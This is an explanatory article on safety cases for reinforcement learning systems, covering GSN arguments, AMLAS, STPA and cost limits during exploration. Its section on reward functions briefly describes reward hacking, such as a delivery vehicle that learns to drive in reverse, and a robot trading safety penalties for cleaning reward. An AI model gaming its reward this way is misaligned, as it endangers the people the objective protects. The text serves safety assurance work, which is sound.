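# Safety cases for learning systems: setting and testing objectives for safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift

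## Safety cases, exploration and distributional shift

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and an independent assessor or a regulator examines it before a major decision such as granting a licence. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades. Developers now also write them for learning systems, such as self-driving vehicles.

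Learning complicates the argument because a learning system has to try actions whose results are uncertain, and some of those actions may do harm. Keeping that harm small is the problem of safe exploration. The system may also operate in conditions unlike the ones it learned in, where previously safe behaviour is no longer safe. Engineers call this difference distributional shift, and they call a system robust if it stays safe despite the shift. A safety case for a learning system needs claims about both safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

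### From rule books to arguments

Manufacturers used to claim safety by showing that their products met a regulator's technical requirements. A company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the move from this approach to safety cases in six British industries, where accidents drove much of the change. The 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its 1965 revision, which introduced licensing and with it the duty to produce a safety case. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996 and later required them for ships, land systems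 and military aircraft. In civil aviation, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, treats a safety case as a means of getting a regulator's approval for a service or project.

Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has reached it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the argument must be about outcomes. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and the company must also explain why the test results mean that the system is safe enough. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presume that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Their sample objective for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) is that its yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths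 stays below one in ten million. Goals suit learning systems better than design rules do, because no designer writes out learned behaviour line by line for a regulator to check against the rules.

It is less certain that safety cases improve safety. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on them works better than regulation without them; industries adopted them because spelling out the reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. One well-known failure is the loss of the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, called it an accident waiting to happen and traced it to seven factors that had built up over three decades. His published review blamed, among other things, a tick-box attitude to safety cases. The British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now devotes an appendix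 of its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, to the shortcomings of the Nimrod case, and expects every nuclear safety case to identify its own weaknesses.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. ONR's example is that reactor fuel "maintains its integrity as a barrier to fission product release" in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Writers most easily leave out the argument, because a thick file of test reports can look like proof even when nobody has said what it proves.

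ONR does not require a particular way of setting this out. One common way is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format that researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, maintains the definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how some claims support another. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and an oval marked with an A holds an assumption that the author deliberately leaves unproved.

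Suppose a firm wants to use a mopping robot that learns on the job in an office at night, and worries about water and electricity. Its argument might contain six claims:

- G1: The robot is acceptably safe against electrical accidents on the third floor at night.
- G2: While it is learning, the robot keeps its wet mop at least 30 centimetres from every live socket.
- G3: Once learning has ended, the robot keeps the same distance.
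- G4: A fixed override stops the mop before it comes within 30 centimetres of a socket.
- G5: In rooms like those it learned in, the robot's final behaviour keeps the distance.
- G6: In any other room, the robot stops and calls a person.

Lines with solid arrowheads run from G1, at the top, through a strategy ("argue over the learning period and the time after it") to G2 and G3. G4 supports G2, and is itself supported by a circle that refers to a log of 500 staged approaches to a socket. G5 and G6 together support G3, and each has its own test records. Lines with hollow arrowheads connect G1 to its context (the floor plan and the working hours) and to the assumption that the floor plan shows every live socket.

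The two branches under G1 represent the claim that G2 and G3 together are enough to make G1 true. Chains of support may not loop back, so a claim can never help to support itself. An assumption covers the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to, so one extension lead trailing across the carpet puts all six claims in doubt. If the firm has not yet worked out its support for G6, it marks the box with a hollow diamond to show that the argument is unfinished there. SCSC notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but the diagram makes it easier for a critic to identify the specific step they dispute.

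### How the robot learns

The robot in the example learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical score. At each step it is in a state, which here means its position, the water left in its tank and what its camera picks up. It takes an action, such as moving forward or lowering the mop. It then receives a reward, perhaps one point for each square metre of floor it has cleaned, and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, here one night's work from leaving the charging dock to returning to it.

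Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. The return is R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a constant, usually a little under 1. If γ is 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. The robot runs some episodes, the training program adjusts the policy to make actions with better results more likely, and the cycle repeats. A reward for clean floor does not account for sockets, but engineers can record harm as a separate number, the cost. Constrained learning methods then increase the reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

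A robot that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one, so it must explore by trying actions with uncertain results. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability and the best-known action the rest of the time. If that probability is 5 per cent, a robot that takes 2,000 actions a night chooses about 100 of them at random. The robot is as likely to choose a random action beside a socket as in an empty corridor.

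### The two problems as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described safe exploration and distributional shift in the form that most later work cites. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or have a sound objective that is impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong to a third case, in which the objective is correct but the learning process causes the harm.

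*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Methods it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot that had never encountered pets might try to wash an office pet with soap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the example of the mop and the outlet.

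Amodei and colleagues observed that engineers usually handle the dangers of exploration with hard-coded rules. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. They also noted that purposeful exploration can do more damage than random exploration, because consistently following a bad plan can take a system further into danger than random moves would. Still, they thought danger was often predictable from very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

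"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes distributional shift as training a model on data from one distribution, p₀, and using it on data from another, p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second requirement matters for a safety case because a model can fail without any warning. Several of the researchers had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that the systems did poorly on noisy speech but had high confidence in their wrong transcriptions. A safety check that relies on a learned component, such as a camera system that judges whether a path is clear, can fail in the same way.

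### Two meanings of exploration

Developers have conflicting aims for exploration in safety arguments. They want to limit it because it can cause harm, but they also want to encourage it because it is how a system encounters the range of situations it will have to handle. Amodei and colleagues note that exploration can destroy the system or trap it in states it cannot leave, but that it is also necessary for finding the states on which good performance depends.

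Claims about harm during learning and claims about coverage need separate measures. Harm can be measured in incidents per hour of learning, and coverage by how much of the operating domain (the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work) the training included. If the mopping robot made only 40 exploratory moves in its first 1,000 hours, that is reassuring evidence about harm, but it is close to worthless as evidence that the robot has practised in enough different rooms, which G5 in the example above needs. A report that a system passed through ten million situations in training describes coverage but not how much damage it did during that training.

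Most ways of making exploration safer narrow the range of situations the system learns about. A drone allowed to experiment freely only at high altitude has time to recover from mistakes, but it learns little about flying near the ground. Expert demonstrations remove much of the need to explore, though they cover only the situations the expert encountered. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, but the system learns only about situations as the simulator models them. Amodei and colleagues therefore expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

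### Where the two problems meet

Distributional shift can come from outside a learning system, as when the firm moves to a new building or winter comes. The system also causes shift itself, because its policy determines which situations it gets into, and learning changes the policy.

Suppose the mopping robot has one electrical incident per 1,000 hours in corridors and 20 per 1,000 hours in kitchens. Under its early policy, it spends 98 per cent of its time in corridors and the rest in kitchens, so its overall rate is about 1.4 incidents per 1,000 hours. Within weeks, it learns that kitchens are dirtier and earn more reward, and it starts spending 30 per cent of its time there. The overall rate rises to 6.7, almost five times as high, although the building and the rate in each place have not changed. A safety case that quoted the early figure would then be wrong.

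Amodei and colleagues discuss a standard statistical correction, which assumes that the frequency of situations changes but what happens in each kind of situation does not (the covariate shift assumption). The analyst multiplies each old observation by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of the new frequency of situation x to the old one. Kitchen hours went from 2 to 30 per cent, so each old kitchen hour counts fifteen times. But 100 hours under the early policy include only two kitchen hours, most likely with no incidents, so the weighted count of kitchen incidents would still be zero. The estimate becomes extremely unstable unless the old and new conditions are close. Amodei and colleagues also consider the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable. This is a serious fault in a safety argument because the correction can fail without anyone noticing.

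Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, faced the same difficulty with a robot arm. A common precaution is to train a robot in an isolated space where it can break nothing important. If the robot will later work beside people, this precaution creates a distributional shift, because the isolated space has no people in it. Training in a simulator creates a similar mismatch. They let the arm adapt in its new setting under a low limit on torque (the turning force of its motors) and raised the limit only as the arm showed that it could work safely. They wanted the expected damage to stay within bounds at every step of learning, since a guarantee that holds only for the finished policy does not prevent damage during learning.

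Raising the torque limit changes which states the arm reaches, so a failure rate measured under the old limit no longer describes the arm under the new one. Held and colleagues could not easily calculate this effect, so they used the states from the previous round of training as an approximation. They also had no data on torques above the old limit, because the limit had prevented them. They therefore assumed that any torque even slightly above it might be unsafe.

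This kind of caution slows learning or keeps a robot weak for longer than necessary. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system in unfamiliar conditions could instead run low-stakes experiments, as a chemist first tries a potentially dangerous reaction in a controlled setting. Exploration then becomes one remedy for distributional shift, provided that someone has already established which experiments are low-stakes.

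## From a hazard to an objective that can be tested

Engineers need to know what accidents the system could cause before they can decide which experiments are low-stakes. In safety engineering, an accident is harm that occurs, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives the example of a canister of high-pressure gas. The gas is the hazard, a violent rupture is the accident, and a stronger wall or a release valve reduces the risk.

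An engineer cannot test the statement "the canister is safe", but can test whether the valve opens at 10 bar. Turning a general safety statement into a testable one takes more steps when a component has learned its behaviour. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method. The engineer starts from a hazard of the whole system and writes a system safety requirement, which limits how often or how severely the hazard may arise. The engineer then works out what the learned component must do to keep the system within that limit, and expresses this as a quantity that a test can measure.

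### From a missed stop sign to a percentage

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping. The system requirement is a maximum number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which engineers might take from the record of a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car passes in 1,000 miles gives the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and passes 200 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 20,000.

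The learned component is an object detector that examines frames from a video camera. The car gets many frames of each sign, so the detector does not have to succeed in all of them. Engineers work out how many detections the car needs before it responds, and how far from the sign it must start braking at top speed on a bad road. From this, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They also require that it place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

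Developers usually measure object detectors by mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real objects the detector finds, the share of its detections that are real, and how closely its boxes fit the objects. Paterson and colleagues turn their three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for stop signs. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign, and obstruction of up to half the sign.

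Each step can lose some of the original meaning. It is unclear whether the 95 per cent requirement applies to each sign or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames, a detector could pass while completely missing one sign in twenty, which is a thousand times the limit in the example above. In the final score, well-fitting boxes can also make up for missed signs. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and point out that some errors are more dangerous than others of the same kind. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph, but a plain count of errors treats them alike. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask engineers to justify the threshold by showing that a detector that reaches it also meets the three requirements. They still list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

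### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins and colleagues developed it at the University of York for components that learn from labelled examples before anyone puts them to use. Each of its six stages ends with the engineers filling in a ready-made argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, with evidence from their own project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking, puts the number of evidence documents from the whole process at 34. The main ones are these:

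| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking that they are valid |
| 3. Data management | Measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking the data |
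| 4. Model learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Measurable requirements; verification data; the model | Verification results and a log of the methods |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment and system; the model; operating scenarios | A log of erroneous behaviour; results of testing the model inside the system |

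The requirements from stage 1 describe what the component must do in its setting without mentioning machine learning, and they account for any backup component or human supervisor that could catch its mistakes. Stage 2 must produce at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which here means performing well on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data.

In stage 3, the team writes requirements for the data under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. German photographs, for instance, need sorting before they are relevant to a car for British roads, because some German signs do not exist in Britain. Completeness is harder to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues get 16,856 combinations from just 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that the data for most practical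 systems will have gaps, but expect the team to find them and explain why they do not matter.

Unlike the other two datasets, the verification data are meant to find realistic situations in which the model fails. A separate group collects them and hides them from the developers, who could otherwise fix the individual failures without fixing the underlying weakness. Engineers may also use mathematical proof in stage 5, but they have to prove a property that is relevant to safety. For example, a proof that a network gives the same answer when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how it performs in rain.

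Stage 6 covers cases where the assumptions behind the model stop holding. If engineers verified a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. Paterson and colleagues' 2025 version adds a log of deployment assumptions and a check that the hardware matches them. They also want the system to compare the component's performance with its requirements during use, and to switch to another component or operating mode if the component falls short.

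Teams often have to return to earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers went back to the hazard analysis after a new hazard emerged in deployment. The tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The early stages can also be the hardest, as they were for the developers of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was before they could write requirements for the model.

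### Plans in place of datasets

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. The scoping stage stays the same, but Stage 2 changes because a policy chooses actions, whereas a detector only produces detections. The requirements on a policy that controls a whole vehicle are nearly the same as those on the vehicle, while the requirements on a policy that only steers are narrower. Engineers also have to judge sequences of actions, because driving towards a wall is harmless from ten metres away but becomes dangerous if the vehicle keeps going.

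Stage 3 changes most. In ordinary AMLAS, the team collects the data before training and can inspect them. A reinforcement learning system produces its own data as it acts, and a different policy would produce different data. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the three datasets with three plans:

- The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how episodes start and end, how the system perceives its state and carries out its actions, and how the team will follow its progress.
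- The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the policies they produce.
- An independent team writes the verification plan, which aims to find out whether and when the final policy fails. The developers do not see it while they are building the system.

The four headings for data still apply, but to whatever generates the states. An accurate simulator reproduces the real dynamics, and a complete one covers the operating environment. Its output is relevant if it resembles the deployed system's sensor data. Balance depends on the training plan, which should make the system explore and return to states where it needs more practice.

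An assessor learns less from a training plan than from a dataset. The assessor can count the foggy photographs in a dataset, but cannot tell from a plan how often the system will visit foggy places. That depends on the policy the system learns and on the reward function, which the team does not design until stage 4. Imrie and colleagues recognise that stages 3 and 4 overlap here and leave the problem to future work. Until someone solves it, a safety case needs records of the states the system visited as well as the plan.

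The remaining changes are smaller. The development log in stage 4 must include the reward function and any separate cost function. The log of erroneous behaviour in stage 6 must record sequences of states, since the cause of a crash may occur many steps earlier.

### The parts of a complete objective

Requirements like those for the stop-sign detector contain a quantity and a limit. Engineers testing a safety objective and assessors judging the result also need to know the population of situations it covers, the phase it applies to, the required confidence and what happens if the system breaches the limit.

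The quantity must be something a person or an instrument can record, such as a distance or a number of collisions. It should track the harm closely enough that a good result means a safer system. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for the limit: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of experts and other people affected. The wording of a limit matters as much as its source. One of Imrie and colleagues' requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". They later test whether the probability of a collision is at most 0.1, but a reader could take the sentence to require only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding one.

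A failure rate depends on the mix of situations in which it is measured. The mopping robot has far more electrical incidents in kitchens than in corridors, so the firm could raise or lower the measured rate by choosing where to test it. The objective should therefore specify the situations and how often each occurs, or set a separate limit for each kind of situation.

An objective can apply to training, use or both. In the training plan for the delivery vehicle, an episode can last 500 steps so that the vehicle explores more, although it must reach its goal before its energy runs out after 250. Exceeding 250 steps does no harm in a simulator but would strand a physical vehicle, so an objective for training on real roads would need its own limit.

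The required confidence determines how much testing is enough. A detector that finds the sign in 95 of 100 frames and one that finds it in 9,500 of 10,000 have the same score, but the second result is much stronger evidence. Paterson and colleagues give percentages but no confidence level in their example requirements, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same results meet them.

The last part of the objective should state what the system does immediately after it exceeds a limit and who decides whether it may start again. A system that keeps operating after a breach can do the same damage again, and a learning system may have earned reward for doing it.

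"The robot explores safely" contains none of these parts. For the mopping robot, the firm could write instead:

> While learning on the third floor between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., the robot brings its wet mop within 30 centimetres of a live socket less than once per 1,000 hours of operation. The firm shows this with 95 per cent confidence, using the mix of rooms in the robot's nightly schedule. After any breach, the robot raises its mop and stops, and an engineer must find the cause before learning resumes.

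The numbers are invented, but they can be used to calculate the amount of testing required. If breaches happened independently and at a constant rate, the firm would need about 3,000 hours without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours. At ten hours a night, a single robot would take 300 nights. The firm also cannot run these tests beside live sockets, because it would be taking the risk that the evidence is supposed to rule out. It could disconnect the sockets during the trial, which would remove the danger without changing the robot's movements.

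The assumption of a constant rate is harder to justify, because the robot's policy changes as it learns. An override that stops the mop near a socket stays fixed, so the firm can test it by itself and base most of the claim on it. Writing out the full objective can therefore change the design as well as the test programme.

### Why a reward function cannot stand in

Putting safety into the reward does not replace this work. Developers could subtract points whenever the robot approaches a socket and train it until the reward stops rising, but the high score would not by itself show that the robot is safe.

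When rewards and penalties are added together, the robot can offset harm with useful work. Suppose it earns one point for each square metre it cleans and loses 20 points each time its mop gets too close to a socket. If it has to pass too close to a socket to reach 30 square metres of dirty floor, doing so gains it 10 points overall. Training will make that behaviour more likely, although it breaks the safety objective every night. A larger penalty would change the result here, but we cannot work out from the size of a penalty how many breaches per 1,000 hours the final policy will cause.

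Discounting distorts the balance further. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 points that arrives fifty steps later weighs only about five points in the current decision. A robot could rationally collect a nearby patch of dirt worth six points even if doing so led to the accident. Simply making every penalty enormous would not solve the problem. Bragg and Habli note that overly protective rewards and costs can remove most of the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while liberal ones can greatly increase the risk.

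The reward can also be wrong. In reward hacking, a policy scores highly by behaving in a way its designers did not want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo although it reaches its goal. A test that measures only the reward cannot reveal this danger, because the reward does not account for it. The formula they print for their own vehicle subtracts a penalty from the reward but gives the penalty for a collision as minus ten, so, read literally, a collision earns ten points. The error is presumably in the printed formula and not in the program, but an assessor who looked only at total reward could not tell.

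Imrie and colleagues therefore use the reward to check whether learning is progressing, and want verification to measure quantities specific to the hazard, especially in situations that could be unsafe. Constrained learning methods limit a separate measure of harm, which prevents the system from explicitly trading harm for reward. The finished policy still needs testing against the objective, because setting a limit in training does not show that the policy stays within it.

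### Finding hazards in a learned policy

An objective can cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. A common way to look for hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts name the losses and hazards, then diagram who or what controls the system. They look for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, work out why those actions might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

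Turning a hazard into a testable objective is difficult to do well for any learning system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports an analysis of a research-stage reinforcement learning controller for insulin. Three analysts, one of whom had worked closely with physicians, met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete this and one other analysis.

A neural network is harder to analyze because it has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance to put in a diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the mission instead of the controller, training the policy on the whole task and then evaluating it on each phase separately. Analysts can find the phases by following the task through time, asking experts, or grouping states in which the network shows similar internal activity.

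Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. The losses include death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. One hazard that could lead to these losses is flying too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. If the drone breaches that limit, a second constraint requires the system to detect the breach and act to prevent a collision. They divide the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

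In each phase, analysts look for actions that are too strong or too weak, too early or too late, missing, or of the right kind but wrong for the context. They then disturb the simulation to see what causes such actions, for example by adding sensor noise, blocking up to half the field of view, delaying the motors by up to five time steps or raising the wind to 40 miles an hour. They use the results to state the range of conditions in which the policy operates safely, and to change its reward or training. After retraining, they repeat the analysis, starting with the division into phases.

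Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot provide formal guarantees for arbitrary neural networks, and that people still have to interpret the results. Testing six values of each of their eight disturbances in every combination would take about 1.7 million settings, so they concentrate their tests on the regions they consider most critical. They identified the three phases of the drone's flight by studying successful flights, but a failing flight may go through a phase that no successful flight contains, such as recovering from a near-collision. Testing the phases separately may also miss problems in the transitions between them. Analysts could reduce both gaps by including failed flights and testing the transitions.

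### From the component to the whole system

Even a perfect argument about a component proves little about the whole system. In AMLAS, the argument for the component explicitly assumes that the system safety requirements are right. The safety case for the whole system has to state that assumption as a claim and support it. The claim that the detector finds 95 per cent of stop signs in nearby frames helps to show that the car stops at junctions, but only alongside claims about the camera, the decision software and the brakes. With a camera that takes half as many frames per second, the detector can still meet its requirement while the car has half as many chances to respond.

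In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues connect these levels through an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It is balanced because it considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it links technical claims about a model to claims about the system and the people it affects, so that a reader can trace one to the other. It is grounded in established safety practice, which involves assessing risk in context and requiring more evidence when more is at stake. Under this approach, a developer cannot present a good result for a model as a safety case without explaining how that result reduces a risk where people will use the system.

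Bragg and Habli had already proposed a top-level argument for a system that keeps learning while in use. Its main claim is that the reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe, with definitions of "acceptably safe", the system and its environment attached. Four claims support it:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to reward or cost, the change introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
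- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state, which usually means one with limited functions.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The claim about safe changes is the hardest to support. Engineers using AMLAS verify one trained model and can repeat their tests after an update, but a system that learns continually keeps changing slightly, so tests of an earlier policy support claims only about that policy. Bragg and Habli aim to show what a full safety case would have to establish, and they do not supply evidence for any of the four claims.

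Bragg and Habli identify seven areas that affect the strength of the argument, two of which concern the meaning of "acceptably safe". People disagree about which values a system should embody, and no test can settle whose view counts. Developers must also decide whether the benefits of a learning system outweigh its risks, although they cannot know before deployment that each decision it makes will be safe. Bragg and Habli do not assume that the cautious choice is always best. Humans also struggle with safety decisions, and a system might learn to reduce a risk in ways its designers had not foreseen.

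The first technical difficulty is choosing rewards and costs, since the system has to learn from bad outcomes without causing harm. It also needs warning signs that appear before an accident, because a record of past accidents cannot prevent the first one. Finding these signs requires some understanding of how the policy behaves, which is hard to obtain from a neural network. The move to a fail-safe state depends on the same warnings, and switching at the wrong time can be dangerous. A self-driving car that suddenly returns control to the driver at high speed may create a greater hazard than one that slows down first.

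Bragg and Habli also consider whether a system should update its own safety case as it learns, since fixed warning signs may become outdated. They call this idea highly contentious. It would weaken the independence that a safety case normally relies on, because the system being examined would produce the evidence in its own favour.

The remaining question is how far to restrict learning. Limits set before deployment can rule out dangerous behaviour and make the system easier to analyse, but they can also prevent it from finding a safer course of action than its designers had in mind. Bragg and Habli suggest letting the system make its mistakes in a simulator, although they recognise that simulations differ from reality. An engineer who allows learning outside the simulator has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and which the system must never make.

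## Objectives that limit harm during exploration

An exploration limit is a safety objective that restricts the harm a system does, or the states it reaches, while it is still learning. It is harder to write than a limit on a finished system because training produces a long series of policies, and the early ones are usually the most dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks for studying this problem, describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Engineers who accept less than this ideal must state how much less, and there are at least five ways to do so. The choice matters because a training run can meet one form of limit while badly breaching another that looks similar.

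### Expected cost per episode

Most researchers start from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the formal model of the states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning, together with the probability of each next state. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ at each step and a limit d. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

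E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where the sum covers one episode and E means the average over chance. In plain words, if the system ran the same policy for a very large number of episodes, its cost would average no more than d per episode.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the CMDP as the standard way to state the problem. They argued, in part, that a cost carries over between tasks better than a reward does. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product needs a new reward, but the same cost for hitting a person still applies.

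The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so it does not control how collisions are spread across episodes. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a vehicle can meet the limit by colliding once in every ten episodes, or by completing 99 episodes without a collision and having ten collisions in the hundredth. Engineers who want to rule out the second pattern can limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the second pattern, the average for the worst 1 per cent of episodes is 10.

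Many versions of the formula also discount later costs, as they do later rewards, so a collision late in a long episode hardly counts. A safety case should therefore use the undiscounted cost.

The formula also applies to one policy at a time, so an objective must specify which policies have to meet the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms meet it only after learning has converged. The paper instead requires the policy in every episode to meet the limit, including the first. Even this stricter requirement would allow the vehicle about 1,000 collisions in 10,000 training episodes.

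### Total cost over the whole of training

A limit on total cost adds up the harm from every training episode:

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N ≤ D

Here Cₙ is the cost of episode n, N is the number of training episodes and D is the most harm the firm will accept from training as a whole. Engineers can measure the total cost directly and stop training when it reaches D.

Tests of the final policy reveal almost nothing about the harm done during exploration. Suppose a vehicle collides 200 times in 10,000 training episodes, and the finished vehicle collides once in 1,000 episodes. The training rate is 0.02 collisions per episode, twenty times the final rate, but an assessor who looked only at the finished vehicle would miss all 200 training collisions.

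Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to measure safety during training. Some earlier researchers had compared graphs of cost by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes, while others had counted visits to undesirable states. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. They insisted that it cover everything the system did in training, since separate test runs can look safer than the training itself.

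They chose this measure for several reasons. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and researchers can compare runs of different lengths. The measure counts costs below the limit as well as above it, because equal amounts of cost usually represent equal risk. It is also easy to compare with a CMDP limit. Their tasks allow a cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Over the 10 million steps they used to train their simpler robots, that rate still allows 250,000 units of cost, or one unsafe step in forty.

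Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can dilute a bad start. If the vehicle with 200 collisions trained for another 90,000 episodes at its final rate, it would have about 90 more collisions, but its average would fall from 0.02 to 0.0029 per episode. A safety case should therefore report the total as well as the rate.

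Their ranking rule also gives harm in training a secondary role. A method whose final policy breaches the limit ranks below every method whose final policy meets it. Harm in training, measured by cost rate, matters only when comparing methods that meet the limit, and even then a better return can offset it. This is reasonable for simulated robots, but a developer training on real roads would need a limit on harm in training that could disqualify a method.

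### How recent benchmarks count it

Evaluations still focus mostly on the final policy. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares seven safe learning methods on eight simulated tasks. Its main results give the final policy's reward and cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, and it classifies a policy as safe if its cost is below 25.

In an appendix, they also measure how far a method exceeds the limit during training. They take the policy's cost at successive points in training, count only the part above the limit of 25, average it over the run and divide by 25. A score of 0 means the measured cost never exceeded the limit, and a score of 0.5 means the average excess was half the limit. On a task in which a humanoid figure must move forward without speeding, three of the four methods they examined exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at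 the end. One of the three had an average excess larger than the limit.

Unlike the cost rate, this score measures compliance with the limit and cannot be used to estimate how many accidents training caused. A method with a steady cost of 24 per episode scores 0, as does a method that never does anything unsafe.

Other recent work uses different measures:

- *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training rounds in which the average cost exceeds the limit, and how quickly a method recovers. It starts counting only after the first 30 per cent of training, and so leaves out the period when the policy is least experienced.
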